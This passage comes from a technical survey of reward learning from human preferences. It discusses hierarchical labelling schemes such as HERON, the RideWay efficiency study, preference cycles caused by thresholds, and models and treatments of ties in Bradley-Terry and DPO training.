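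Graded comparisons can partly serve the same purpose. Zhang and colleagues used answers such as "slightly better" and "significantly better" to train a model with a mean and a spread. They assigned each answer a fixed range of reward differences. For example, a difference below 0.5 counts as a tie, and one above 1.5 as a significant preference. With these limits fixed, the scale of the rewards is no longer arbitrary, because multiplying them all by ten would change the predictions.

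On MultiPref, this raised the AUROC for finding divisive pairs from 0.458 to 0.615, while accuracy in predicting individual votes stayed at 66%. On HelpSteer2, a model that predicted the whole distribution of scores from 1 to 5 reached 0.648. These models are better than guessing but would still miss many divisive pairs. They are most useful to a developer who plans to handle those pairs differently, for example by sending them to more annotators. The ordinary model was just as good at choosing winners.

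### Evidence from trajectories

No published trajectory study appears to compare these four treatments on the same human votes. The closest is the experiment by Metcalf and colleagues described earlier, where training on random pairs worked better for walking than training on high-agreement pairs. It tests filtering but not soft labels or models of spread.

Kaufmann and colleagues also tested ResponseRank on three simulated robots and a driving task. Agents trained with it generally did better than agents trained with the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, but each setting had only five runs and the differences were often within the margin of error. The preferences came from the simulator's rewards, and the method ranked pairs by the difference in simulated return. The experiment suggests that knowing the strength of a preference can help train a robot, but it involved no disagreement between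 people.

A developer with several votes per pair can run the missing comparison without collecting more training labels. Metcalf and colleagues collected 50 votes on every pair, which would suit this comparison well. The developer could draw four votes per pair, train a reward model under each treatment, and compare each model's predictions with the full vote shares on held-out pairs. To test whether dropping pairs helps because the remaining ones are clearer, the comparison should include a model trained on a random set of pairs as large as the set that remains.

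## Hierarchical schemes that compare trajectories one criterion at a time

Developers can try to prevent split votes with a hierarchical scheme, in which everyone compares trajectories on the same criteria in the same order. Soft labels, filtering and the other treatments of split pairs apply only after people have voted. Under a hierarchical scheme, annotators compare two trajectories on the most important criterion and move to the next only if the difference is below a threshold, which is the smallest difference on that criterion that counts as decisive.

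Christiano and colleagues' instructions for Hopper were an informal scheme of this kind. They put distance first and height second, but annotators had to decide for themselves what counted as "roughly tied". A stricter scheme sets a numerical threshold for ties.

### How HERON labels a pair

In HERON (Hierarchical Preference-based Reinforcement Learning), a computer applies the rule and nobody looks at the pairs. Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Hierarchical Preference Design*, set out the method in a revision of a 2023 paper. The developer needs several measurements of each trajectory, such as the length of the queue at a traffic light. An expert ranks these signals by importance, and the computer labels each pair in four steps:

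1. Add up the most important signal over each segment.
2. If the totals differ by more than the threshold, choose the segment with the better total and stop.
3. If they don't, repeat the comparison with the next signal.
4. If the segments are close on every signal, discard the pair.

The default threshold is one standard deviation of the signal across the collected data. Suppose the expert ranks queue length first, waiting time second and cars through the junction third, and two segments from a traffic simulation have the following totals.

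| Level | Signal | Segment 1 | Segment 2 | Difference | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Queue length (lower is better) | 140 | 148 | 8 | 12 | Too close, continue |
| 2 | Waiting time (lower is better) | 610 | 480 | 130 | 90 | Choose segment 2 |
| 3 | Cars through (higher is better) | 95 | 60 | 35 | 15 | Not reached |

Segment 2 wins, although segment 1 has a slightly shorter queue and lets 35 more cars through. Segment 1 would have won if the expert had ranked the number of cars first, or if the queue threshold had been 5 instead of 12.

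If a signal follows a normal distribution, two random segments differ by more than one standard deviation 48% of the time. With independent signals, the first level would therefore decide 48% of pairs, the second 25% and the third 13%. With three signals, the computer would discard the remaining 14%. In the traffic experiment, however, Bukharin and colleagues found that each level decided a similar share of pairs, so those signals probably weren't both normal and independent.

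The researchers report that thresholds from zero to two standard deviations worked well. At zero, the first signal decides every pair unless the totals are exactly equal, so the lower levels hardly matter. At two standard deviations, each level decides only 16% of the pairs that reach it under the normal assumption, and with three signals the computer would discard 60% of all pairs. If such different thresholds produce similar agents, the lower levels may not have contributed much in that test.

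After labelling the pairs, Bukharin and colleagues train an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model on them, leaving out ties because including them made a negligible difference. They can then train an agent, record its new behaviour and repeat the process. If they recalculate the standard deviation each time, the threshold shrinks as the agent's runs become more alike, so smaller differences start to decide pairs.

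### Traffic, code and robots

The traffic experiment used four agents, each controlling the lights at one junction of a small simulated grid. The researchers scored the agents with an existing formula that combined six signals, including queues, delays and emergency stops. Agents trained with HERON scored higher than agents trained on other weighted sums of the signals (p < 0.005). They also scored higher than agents trained on the scoring formula itself. HERON's labels can't represent the goal more accurately than the formula that defines it, so the learned reward was presumably easier to learn from.

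Agents also did better on queue length, waiting time or delay when the researchers moved that signal up to second place in the ranking. When waiting time was ranked low, performance on the original formula became unstable, perhaps because the agents left some cars waiting for a long time. A weighted sum with automatically tuned weights could also produce good agents, but it took 5 to 15 times as many tuning runs as HERON.

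For code generation, HERON ranked programs by the share of tests they passed, then by the type of error, then by similarity to an expert's program. The comparison method, CodeRL, used hand-set rewards, from −1 for failing to compile to 1 for passing every test. On APPS, a collection of programming problems, the HERON-trained model solved 1.72% of problems with one attempt and 10.2% with 50 attempts, against 1.71% and 9.8% for CodeRL. These scores are now mainly of historical interest, and HERON's small advantage may not come from the ordered criteria, because the researchers also multiplied its reward by an extra factor tuned for this task.

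The robot tasks had no obvious ranking of signals. The table gives each agent's normalised reward, which the researchers measured with the simulator's own formula.

| Training reward | Ant | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator's own reward | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Hand-weighted sum | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| HERON | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

HERON did clearly better than the weighted sum only on Ant, a four-legged robot. On HalfCheetah the two performed almost equally, and both did far worse than training on the simulator's own reward. A ranking can produce a usable agent on such tasks, but it doesn't replace a good reward function.

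One experiment in the paper started from human judgments, though of language-model responses. People scored each response for correctness, helpfulness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and HERON used the scores to compare responses on those criteria in that order. AI judges preferred the resulting model to its starting point 64.6% of the time, compared with 57.1% for a model trained on a weighted sum of the scores. But the two models were also trained with different algorithms, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of ranking the criteria.

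### The disagreement moves to the ranking

Two computers using the same ranking of criteria, thresholds and measurements will give every pair the same label. This is not evidence of whether people would agree, because nobody has judged the pairs. People can now disagree about the order of the criteria instead of about individual pairs.

Suppose one developer ranks speed above steadiness and another does the reverse. If the robots differ decisively on only one criterion, both rankings give the same label. The labels conflict only when one robot is decisively faster and the other is decisively steadier. With independent, normally distributed signals and the default thresholds, that happens on 11.5% of all pairs, or about 16% of the pairs that receive a label. If faster robots tend to be less steady, conflicts will be more common.

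Arguing about one ranking of criteria is still easier than arguing about thousands of pairs of trajectories. The people responsible for the agent can see the choice, explain it, and relabel the whole dataset in seconds if they change their minds. But the method needs a measurement for every criterion, and sensors can't measure some criteria, such as whether a walk looks natural.

If the criteria are about equally important, Bukharin and colleagues suggest swapping their order at random for some pairs, though they didn't test this. Suppose 60% of people would put speed first and 40% would put steadiness first. A computer that chooses between the two orders with those probabilities will produce a 60/40 split wherever speed and steadiness conflict decisively. A fixed ranking would hide this disagreement, but to reproduce it, the developer first has to ask people which order they prefer.

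### What people preferred in RideWay

*RideWay* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested fixed rankings against human choices. The RideWay benchmark tests language-model agents that book rides by talking to a simulated user and calling software tools. Three AI judges first decided whether each run had completed its task, and people compared only pairs of successful runs on the same task. To check the first step, a person independently judged 75 runs and agreed with the AI judges on 90.7% of them.

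Annotators read both transcripts in full and chose the more efficient run, or called a tie. Their instructions were to look for avoidable detours, such as repeated searches or unnecessary questions, and to ignore tone and politeness. They didn't see which model had produced a run or how many steps it had taken. Nobody gave them an order of criteria, so the researchers could test afterwards which order matched their choices.

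The researchers counted two kinds of excess effort. Extra turns were messages to the user beyond the number a human agent typically needed for the same task, and extra tool calls were defined in the same way. From 320 votes, the researchers fitted a cost for each run:

$$C = 0.1235 \times \text{extra tool calls} + 0.2448 \times \text{extra turns}.$$

An extra turn therefore adds about twice as much to the cost $C$ as an extra tool call. The probability that an annotator prefers run 1 to run 2 is $\sigma(C_2 - C_1)$, which is the Bradley-Terry formula with reward $-C$.

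This weighted score can rank runs differently from a rule that compares turns first and uses tool calls only to break ties. Suppose run 1 has one extra turn and six extra tool calls, while run 2 has two extra turns and no extra tool calls. The turns-first rule ranks run 1 higher. The weighted penalties are 0.99 for run 1 and 0.49 for run 2, so the weighted score gives run 2 a 62% probability of being preferred.

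Han and colleagues then compared several rules on 80 new votes from tasks they hadn't used for fitting. Five were ties, which left 75 pairs with a preferred run. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Rule | Pairs it could rank | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns first, then tool calls | 75 | 60 | 0.800 |
| Weighted score | 75 | 59 | 0.787 |
| Turns and tool calls weighted equally | 75 | 58 | 0.773 |
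| Turns only | 53 | 49 | 0.925 |
| Tool calls first, then turns | 75 | 32 | 0.427 |

The turns-first rule was right on one more pair than the weighted score, out of 75. The two rules give the same answer on most pairs, so few pairs can show which is more accurate. If they disagreed on seven pairs, for example, the turns-first rule would have been right on four and the weighted score on three. Han and colleagues resampled the pairs many times and found that the weighted score's accuracy could plausibly be between 7 points lower and 4 points higher than the turns-first rule's (a 90% interval). They prefer the weighted score because it gives each run a number that they can average across tasks.

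The order of the criteria made a much larger difference. Putting tool calls first would have reversed the human choice on 43 of the 75 pairs. That figure depends partly on the choice of pairs, since the researchers deliberately included runs with more tool calls but fewer turns. The two orders would conflict less often on random pairs.

The second level of the turns-first rule was no better than guessing. In 22 of the 75 pairs, the runs had the same number of extra turns and differed only in tool calls. Annotators preferred the run with fewer tool calls in 11 of these pairs and the run with more in the other 11. Any advantage the rule had over guessing therefore came from the 53 pairs with different numbers of extra turns.

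Extra tool calls can be useful, which explains why their number is a poor predictor of which run annotators prefer. In one task, the user asked for a male driver and no smoking, then changed the pickup time. One agent made 5 tool calls but lost these preferences. The annotator preferred the other agent, which made 10 and applied them to the new booking. Han and colleagues examined the 11 pairs in which people preferred the run with more calls, and concluded that in all 11 the extra calls mainly served to check or protect something the user wanted.

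Annotators agreed with each other much more than they agreed with the count. A second annotator gave the same answer as the first on 18 of 23 pairs that differed only in tool calls (78.3%, kappa 0.658) and on all 17 pairs that differed in turns. Both samples are small, so the true agreement could be anywhere from about 58% to 90% on tool-call pairs and as low as about 80% on turn pairs. If the two kinds of pair were equally hard, all five disagreements would still fall among the tool-call pairs about 5% of the time.

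The results suggest that annotators should judge wasted effort rather than the number of steps. They also suggest a threshold for turns. When the runs differed by more than three extra turns, the weighted score was right on all 41 pairs, but when they differed by one to three, it was right on only 7 of 12. But one person supplied most of the votes, and all the tasks were in Chinese and involved booking rides. A developer with different users will probably need a different order or threshold.

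### Thresholds can produce cycles

The turns-first rule in RideWay has no threshold, so even one extra turn decides the comparison. Adding a threshold makes sense when small differences are mostly noise, but it can make the labels impossible for any reward model to fit.

Suppose a scheme compares robots on speed and then on steadiness, with a threshold of 1 for each. Robot A scores (0, 4), B scores (0.8, 2) and C scores (1.6, 0).

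| Pair | Difference in speed | Difference in steadiness | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.8, too close | 2, in favour of A | A |
| B and C | 0.8, too close | 2, in favour of B | B |
| A and C | 1.6, in favour of C | Not reached | C |

A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so no single set of rewards can fit all three labels. If the three pairs appear equally often in training, the best fit again gives each trajectory in a pair an even chance of being preferred, even though the labels contain no random errors. If the developer labels only A against B and B against C, the model will fit both labels and wrongly predict that A beats C.

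With two criteria, a cycle occurs only when two small differences on the first criterion add up to a decisive one, while the second criterion decisively favours the opposite order in both of those comparisons. Cycles are therefore most likely where the criteria conflict. A developer using computed labels can look for cycles with little effort by labelling every pair in a small group of trajectories and counting the circular triads. Bukharin and colleagues don't report such a count for HERON.

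A developer can avoid cycles by sorting the values of each criterion into fixed bands. If speeds from 0 up to 1 form the slow band and speeds from 1 up to 2 form the fast band, A and B are slow and C is fast. C beats both, and A beats B because it is steadier, so the order is C, A, B. However, speeds of 0.99 and 1.01 fall into different bands although they are nearly equal. A weighted score avoids both cycles and these sharp cutoffs, but the developer has to choose or fit the weights.

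Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, described a three-item cycle of the same form, using job applicants whom an employer compares on intelligence and then on experience. In one experiment, he tested whether people produce such cycles by having students choose between gambles in which a higher prize came with a lower chance of winning. Many picked the higher prize when two gambles were similar and the better chance of winning when they differed more. Tversky selected eight students who had shown this pattern in a first session, and five went on to produce statistically significant cycles.

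Tversky's second experiment is closer to a labelling task. Students compared college applicants who had scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill, and the instructions said that intellectual ability would naturally matter most. He again selected the students who seemed to use a threshold (15 out of 36) and chose new applicants whose scores were close enough together to expose it. About 31% of the triples in their answers were circular, compared with the 20% he would have expected from random mistakes alone. None of the students realised that their choices were circular.

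These experiments show that people can produce cycles under favourable conditions, but they don't show that cycles are common. *Transitivity of preferences* (2011) re-examines Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies and argues that unambiguous evidence of circular preferences is still lacking. Birnbaum (2010) found in four studies that most people combine several attributes, and that very few show the cycles predicted by one well-known threshold rule.

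Birnbaum's findings also count against Bukharin and colleagues' argument that a ranked comparison is a natural model of human decisions. If people usually let several small advantages add up, they must judge differently from how they normally would to follow a strict ranking. A computer following threshold rules, however, will produce a cycle whenever the scores allow one.

People may also seem inconsistent because their preferences change between questions. Basu, Bıyık and colleagues (2019) studied this possibility in simulated driving in *Active Learning of Reward Dynamics from Hierarchical Queries*. In their queries, an annotator watches an opening scene, chooses between two ways for the car to continue, and then chooses between two continuations of the selected clip. "Hierarchical" refers to this sequence, not to a ranking of criteria. A driver who gives way to an aggressive car might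 become impatient and prefer to block the next one, and the sequence of questions lets the reward model represent that change. In a study with ten people, however, the researchers found no significant dependence on mood, and the two reward functions they learned for each person were nearly the same.

### Asking annotators to compare in order

A developer can use ranked criteria with human annotators without calculating the labels. For an agent that uses tools, one reasonable set of questions is:

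1. **Success:** Did each agent complete the task within the user's limits? If only one did, choose it.
2. **Safety:** If the runs are equal on success, did one cause harm or take a serious risk that the other avoided? If so, choose the safer run.
3. **Efficiency:** If they are also close on safety, did one waste noticeably more of the user's time or effort? If so, choose the other run.

If the runs are still close, the annotator calls a tie. RideWay provides a precedent for judging success before efficiency, but the full order is a suggestion that a developer may have reasons to change. In particular, it could rank an agent that completes a task dangerously above one that fails safely. To prevent this, the developer can count any run that breaks a firm safety rule as a failure. Han and colleagues similarly count a completed booking as a failure if it violates the user's constraints.

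Asking about success first can save time. In the LIBERO robot videos described earlier, 67 of the 200 pairs contained one success and one failure, so annotators could decide a third of the pairs on the first question alone. But they have to judge success correctly. In the travel-planning run with the mistaken hotel price, the scheme would remind annotators to check the budget, but they would still have to notice that the apartment's price was for one night. Someone who missed this could reject an honest run at the first level and never compare the runs on the remaining criteria.

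Thresholds for human annotators should describe something they can see. "Two or more unnecessary questions" is easier to apply than "one standard deviation". Even with a clear threshold, two annotators can disagree about a difference that is close to it. One may judge the difference large enough and stop at that criterion, while the other continues to the next. If the next criterion favours the other run, they will give opposite answers.

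The labelling software should therefore store which level decided each answer. This helps to explain split pairs, as in these examples:

| First annotator | Second annotator | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 wins on success | Run 2 wins on efficiency | One annotator misjudged whether a run succeeded | Check the recording |
| Run 1 wins on safety | Run 2 wins on efficiency | They disagree about how serious a risk must be | Clarify the safety threshold |
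| Run 1 wins on efficiency | Run 2 wins on efficiency | The runs are close, or the criterion is unclear | Ask for reasons, then define the term or accept a tie |

The stored levels also show disagreements that don't appear in the final choices. Two people may both choose run 1, one because it was safer and the other because it was quicker. They are likely to choose differently on a pair where the safer run is slower.

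*Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) proposes a related way to get more information from each comparison, by also asking about the features of the trajectories and learning the reward from both kinds of answer. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the deciding level could also indicate how strong a preference is, with a larger reward gap for pairs decided by a more important criterion, but they leave this for future work. However, a small difference in an important criterion can matter less to people than a large difference in a minor one.

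The developer should also ask for an overall preference on some pairs, preferably from annotators who haven't used the ranked questions. Suppose one agent asks two unnecessary questions, while another asks none but wastes 40 tool calls and keeps the user waiting for ten minutes. A strict rule that compares the number of turns first would choose the second agent, and most users might well disagree. If overall preferences often contradict the ranked answers, the developer should change the order of the criteria, widen a threshold or use weights.

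None of the studies in this section compares agreement among annotators who use ranked criteria with agreement among those who don't. HERON calculates its labels, and RideWay's annotators all answered the same overall question about efficiency. A developer could randomly assign annotators either to answer the ranked questions or to simply choose a trajectory, give both groups the same pairs, and compare agreement within each group. Detecting a rise in agreement from 70% to 80% would take roughly 290 pairs if two people in each group judged every pair.

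Higher agreement alone wouldn't be enough, because annotators who always chose the shorter run would agree perfectly. The developer should also run the equal-cost test described earlier, using a third group's overall preferences as the test labels.

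## Keeping, dropping or modelling ties and uncertain answers

Annotators will leave some pairs without a winner, whether they compare trajectories one criterion at a time or as a whole. The developer can train on such a pair as an even split, leave it out, or use a model that gives ties their own probability. The right choice depends on why the annotator didn't pick a side. An annotator who watched two robots cover the same distance in the same posture knows that their rewards are close, but an annotator who couldn't see one of the robots can't tell how much the rewards differ.

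### What a target of 0.5 does to the reward gap

With Christiano and colleagues' target of $y = 0.5$ for a tie, the cross-entropy loss becomes

$$L = -\tfrac12\log\sigma(d) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-d) = \tfrac12\log\bigl[(1+e^{-d})(1+e^{d})\bigr].$$

The product in the brackets is $2 + e^{d} + e^{-d}$, which is the square of $e^{d/2}+e^{-d/2}$. So

$$L = \log\bigl(e^{d/2}+e^{-d/2}\bigr) = \log\bigl(2\cosh(d/2)\bigr).$$

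This loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the gap is 0. It rises equally in both directions, to 0.81 at a gap of 1 and 2.02 at a gap of 4. Training on a tie therefore pulls the two rewards together, whichever clip the model currently scores higher.

Storing an answer as a tie, with a target of 0.5, pulls the reward gap toward zero, which is right for a true tie but wrong for a cannot-tell answer. Suppose the reward model has learned from similar pairs that the left clip is better by 3. At that gap, an answer of "left" gives the loss a slope of only −0.05, because the model already assigns that answer a probability of about 95%. A target of 0.5 gives a slope of +0.45. One cannot-tell answer stored as a tie therefore pushes the gap down as hard as nine or ten correct answers push it up. If annotators can't tell which clip is better in 20% of such pairs because the camera hides a robot, and the developer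 stores those answers as ties, the best-fitting gap falls from 3 to 1.8.

The damage is worse if one kind of behaviour causes most of the cannot-tell answers. In the Pendulum task, the rod sometimes swings off the edge of the screen. Each 0.5 target then pulls the reward for the hidden rod towards the reward for the other clip in the pair, so it ends up near the average. An agent that is still bad at the task could raise its score by swinging the rod out of view. Leaving these pairs out removes that pull, but the model then has to guess a reward for the hidden rod, so it is better to move the camera to keep the rod in view.

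### Two models that predict ties

A 0.5 target counts a tie as half a vote for each clip. The Bradley-Terry model still has only two outcomes, so it can't predict how often people will call a tie. Rao and Kupper (1967) and Davidson (1970) each extended the model so that it can. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes both extensions and applies them to language models.

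Rao and Kupper assume that annotators perceive the reward gap with some error and call a tie when the perceived gap is smaller than a threshold $\alpha$. With $\nu = e^{\alpha}$,

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+\nu e^{R_2}} = \sigma(d-\alpha), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = (\nu^2-1)\,\sigma(d-\alpha)\,\sigma(-d-\alpha).$$

Davidson instead keeps the odds of "first" against "second" at $e^{d}$, as in the Bradley-Terry model, and makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities:

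$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}+2\nu\sqrt{e^{R_1}e^{R_2}}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\nu\sqrt{e^{R_1}e^{R_2}}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}+2\nu\sqrt{e^{R_1}e^{R_2}}}.$$

The parameter $\nu$ is on a different scale in each model. Chen and colleagues set it to 3 for Rao-Kupper and 1 for Davidson, so that two equally good items tie half the time in both.

At a gap of 1.10, or $\log 3$, the Bradley-Terry model predicts a 75/25 split. Under Rao-Kupper, the first clip wins with probability $3/(3+3) = 0.50$ and the second with probability $1/(1+9) = 0.10$, which leaves 0.40 for a tie. Davidson gives the first clip $3/(3+1+2\sqrt3) = 0.40$, the second 0.13, and a tie 0.46. The two models differ more at a gap of 3, where Rao-Kupper predicts ties on 11% of pairs and Davidson on 30%.

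These models can also be used to estimate how much harm the simpler treatments do. The table covers the case where one of these models describes the annotators perfectly, with the same values of $\nu$, but the developer fits an ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

| True gap | Rao-Kupper annotators, ties as 0.5 | Rao-Kupper annotators, ties dropped | Davidson annotators, ties as 0.5 | Davidson annotators, ties dropped |
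|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| 1.10 | 0.85 | 1.61 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| 3.00 | 2.54 | 3.98 | 1.50 | 3.00 |

Giving ties a target of 0.5 shrinks the reward gaps between clips, while dropping ties either widens the gaps or leaves them unchanged. Neither treatment changes which clip scores higher, and any distortion is fairly even across small and large gaps, so either treatment causes little trouble if the developer can rescale the rewards afterwards.

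Davidson's model with $\nu = 1$ is in fact the 0.5 target on a different scale. Its denominator is then the square of $\sqrt{e^{R_1}}+\sqrt{e^{R_2}}$, so

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \sigma(d/2)^2, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 2\,\sigma(d/2)\,\sigma(-d/2).$$

These are the probabilities that two independent Bradley-Terry votes, each with a gap of $d/2$, both go to the first clip and that they split one each. The best-fitting rewards are therefore exactly twice those from a Bradley-Terry model trained with ties at 0.5. This version of Davidson's model has no advantage for a developer who only wants rewards, though it also predicts how often ties will occur.

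### "About Equal" answers in robot studies

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, added an "About Equal" answer to comparisons of robot trajectories. They call the threshold $\delta$ the minimum perceivable difference:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(\delta + R_2 - R_1)}, \qquad P(\text{about equal}) = \bigl(e^{2\delta}-1\bigr)\,P(1 \succ 2)\,P(2 \succ 1).$$

The first expression is $\sigma(d-\delta)$. Substituting $\nu = e^{\delta}$ turns both formulas into Rao and Kupper's, so the two models are the same. The researchers set $\delta$ to 1 in their main simulations, which makes $\nu$ 2.72 and gives equally good clips a 46% chance of a tie.

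The researchers were mainly interested in how a robot should choose its questions. Suppose a robot has to learn how fast to reach for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is possible. Asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 would split the possibilities in half, but nobody could see the difference. The researchers proved that one popular method, volume removal, can do even worse, because it counts showing the same clip twice as a perfect question when the person is forced to choose.

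Their alternative, information gain, subtracts the person's expected uncertainty about the answer from the robot's uncertainty. If every possible reward function predicts a 50/50 answer, both uncertainties are one bit, so the information gain is zero. If half the reward functions make "first" certain and the other half make "second" certain, the robot's uncertainty is one bit and the person's is zero, so the information gain is one bit.

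The simulations covered driving, tossing an object into a basket, reaching past obstacles, and an abstract linear system, with 100 random reward functions for each. Adding an "About Equal" option reduced the number of wrong answers and brought the learned reward closer to the true one. To find out why, Bıyık and colleagues kept the option but discarded the "About Equal" answers. Compared with discarding them, using those answers improved learning on driving, tossing and reaching, but made little difference on the linear system. Offering the option still worked better than forcing a choice when the robot had to learn each simulated person's $\delta$, which ranged from 0 to 2.

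These conditions are favourable because the simulated people followed the same formula that the robot used to interpret them. The study also tested real people, 15 on the simulated driving and tossing tasks and 12 on a physical robot. The participants found the information-gain questions easier (p < 0.005). The human results support choosing pairs that people can tell apart, but they don't test the tie option because the interface offered only strict choices, without an "About Equal" button.

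After each choice in that study, the researchers also asked people whether they could tell the options apart. A developer who needs an answer on every pair could add the same question to record doubt.

### A slider instead of a tie button

If three answers are better than two, more might be better still. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) let people place a slider anywhere from a strong preference for one path to a strong preference for the other, with "About Equal" in the middle. In their user studies, the slider moved in steps of 0.1 from −1 to 1, giving 21 possible answers.

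In 284 simulated driving runs per method, 20 slider answers produced a more accurate reward function than 20 answers of "first", "second" or "About Equal". With information-gain questions, the alignment between the learned and true reward weights was 0.86 for the slider and 0.77 for the three buttons, where 1 is perfect. Driving based on the learned reward improved less, from 97% of the best possible reward with the three buttons to 100% with the slider.

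In two user studies, people then taught a robot how to serve a drink. Both studies compared the slider with the buttons. The first had 18 participants and used randomly chosen questions, and the second had 14 and used information-gain questions. In both, reward functions learned from sliders predicted people's later answers better (p < 0.001). In the main analysis, those later answers also came from sliders, which may have favoured the slider method. People's ratings of the path that the robot had learned did not differ significantly between the methods, and people found the buttons easier to use (p < 0.01).

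Real people were also much less precise than the simulated ones. The simulations added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each slider position, but pilot tests with people suggested 0.35. With that much noise, the difference between neighbouring slider positions means little. I would use three buttons and a cannot-tell answer unless a pilot showed that the slider led to better behaviour. With so few participants, however, the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the methods are equally good.

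### Why studies of ties seem to disagree

Some studies find that ties help, and others find that they make no difference. Much of this conflict arises because researchers compared ties with different alternatives.

In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues compared an annotator that can declare ties with one that always picks the clip with the higher return. The first, called "Equal", gives a target of 0.5 when the true returns of two clips differ by less than 10% of the current agent's average return over a clip of that length. If the agent earns 500 in a run of 1,000 steps, an average 50-step clip is worth 25, and any difference below 2.5 is a tie. The threshold grows as the agent improves. On Quadruped, a simulated four-legged robot, agents trained with the Equal annotator did better than agents trained with the other.

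Ties can be more useful than perfect answers. Metcalf and colleagues' explanation for their crowd's early success fits here too, since the perfect annotator picks a winner even when the clips hardly differ. A tie gives less precise information about the order of the clips but reflects the size of the gap between them more accurately.

Answers from the "Skip" annotator in *B-Pref* also led to better results than perfect answers on Quadruped. Lee and colleagues attribute this to skipping pairs with similar behaviour. However, the annotator skips a pair only when both clips are bad, so it would keep two excellent clips with identical returns. The result suggests that developers can drop pairs of bad clips, but it doesn't show whether they should drop close pairs in general.

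Bukharin and colleagues found that including ties made a negligible difference to HERON, but they compared keeping ties with dropping them, so neither condition forced a winner on a close pair. The two findings are compatible. Forcing a choice on a near-equal pair can do harm, but if the developer doesn't force one, it may not matter much whether they keep or drop the pair.

The simulations by Bıyık and colleagues don't fit this account so easily, since using "About Equal" answers there was usually better than discarding them. The kind of tie probably explains the difference. Suppose robot A is faster by 0.2 metres per second and robot B holds its body 5 centimetres higher. An answer of "A" shows only that the extra speed is worth more than the extra height, while a tie shows that they are worth about the same, which gives an approximate exchange rate between speed and height. Such an answer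 can be very informative when the robot has only a few weights to learn and few questions to learn them from.

In HERON's ties, the two segments are close on every signal, so they involve no trade-offs of this kind. A network trained on the other pairs will usually give both segments similar rewards anyway. The ties most worth keeping are therefore those where the clips look different but the annotator judges them equally good.

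A developer can choose pairs well and still get a high tie rate. Lee and colleagues found that, on Quadruped, choosing pairs by the reward model's uncertainty produced more ties than other methods but trained better agents.

### Ties in language-model training

Chen and colleagues tested ties in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The reward for a response is implicit. It depends on how much more likely the response has become than it was under the original model, called the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For two responses to the same prompt, the reward gap is

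$$d = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(1)} - \log\frac{\pi(2)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(2)}\right],$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\beta$ sets the scale. DPO then uses the Bradley-Terry loss on this gap.

For translation, the researchers generated 32 versions of each sentence and scored them automatically. They paired the best version with the worst as a clear preference, and the two versions with the closest scores as a tie. For summaries, they used DPO's reward gaps to find the closest pair for each prompt, which made ties about 15% of the pairs.

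Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO made the results worse. The researchers had labelled whichever response scored slightly higher as the winner of each tied pair, so the comparison tested forced choices, not targets of 0.5. When they kept the tied pairs but used the Rao-Kupper or Davidson model instead, both reached about the same quality as ordinary DPO on clear pairs alone, with a smaller change from the reference model.

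The experiment does not directly test ordinary DPO with a target of 0.5 for ties. However, as derived above, Davidson's model with $\nu = 1$ has the same loss as DPO with 0.5 targets and half the value of $\beta$, apart from a constant and a factor of two. The model's good results therefore suggest that the 0.5 target would have worked too.

The same paper gives a reason to keep some ties even when dropping them doesn't harm performance. With $\beta = 0.1$, the model trained only on clear pairs gave new tied pairs an average reward gap of 0.7, but the standard deviation was 13.2. It predicted a near-certain preference for most pairs that were nearly equal by design. Training with ties and the Rao-Kupper model cut the standard deviation to 1.3. It also raised the share of new tied pairs correctly classified as ties from 33% to 72%, while accuracy on clear pairs fell from 87% to 75%.

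Zhang and colleagues had less success using small gaps to find pairs that people disagreed about, but their task was different. The two options in each of Chen and colleagues' ties had nearly the same automatic score, whereas people can disagree strongly about two responses that look nothing alike.

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, worked out what happens if annotators follow the Rao-Kupper model but have to pick a winner, and pick at random when they see a tie. On average, random picks have the same effect as a target of 0.5. The learned gap shrinks by an amount that can't exceed

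$$\log\frac{1+\nu^2}{2\nu},$$

which is 0.51 when $\nu = 3$. Liu and colleagues regard this bias as substantial, and for small gaps it is a large fraction. In the table above, it takes about a quarter off a gap of 0.41. But because it shrinks all the gaps by a roughly similar proportion, I doubt that it explains much of the harm from forced choices. The noise in individual labels seems a likelier cause, since a network can memorise a random winner.

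The researchers had no human-labelled dataset with ties to test their method on, so they asked two language models to find pairs of equally good responses in a collection of more than 160,000 pairs. Llama 3 found 847 and Qwen2 found 3,553, so the two models' standards for a tie differed greatly. The advantage of DPO with the Rao-Kupper loss over ordinary DPO grew as the share of tied pairs in the training data rose, and it was clear when every pair was tied.

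That last case explains the advantage. A model trained only on ties has no examples of one response beating another, so it can't learn what people prefer and can only stay close to the reference model. Ordinary DPO did worse because it learned from winner labels that carried little information about preference. Kaufmann and colleagues report that 26% of the annotations in MultiPref are ties, so a better test could now use human ties.

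| Study | What the researchers compared | Source of the ties | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bıyık and colleagues | Using tie answers or discarding them | Simulated annotators | Using them helped on three of four tasks |
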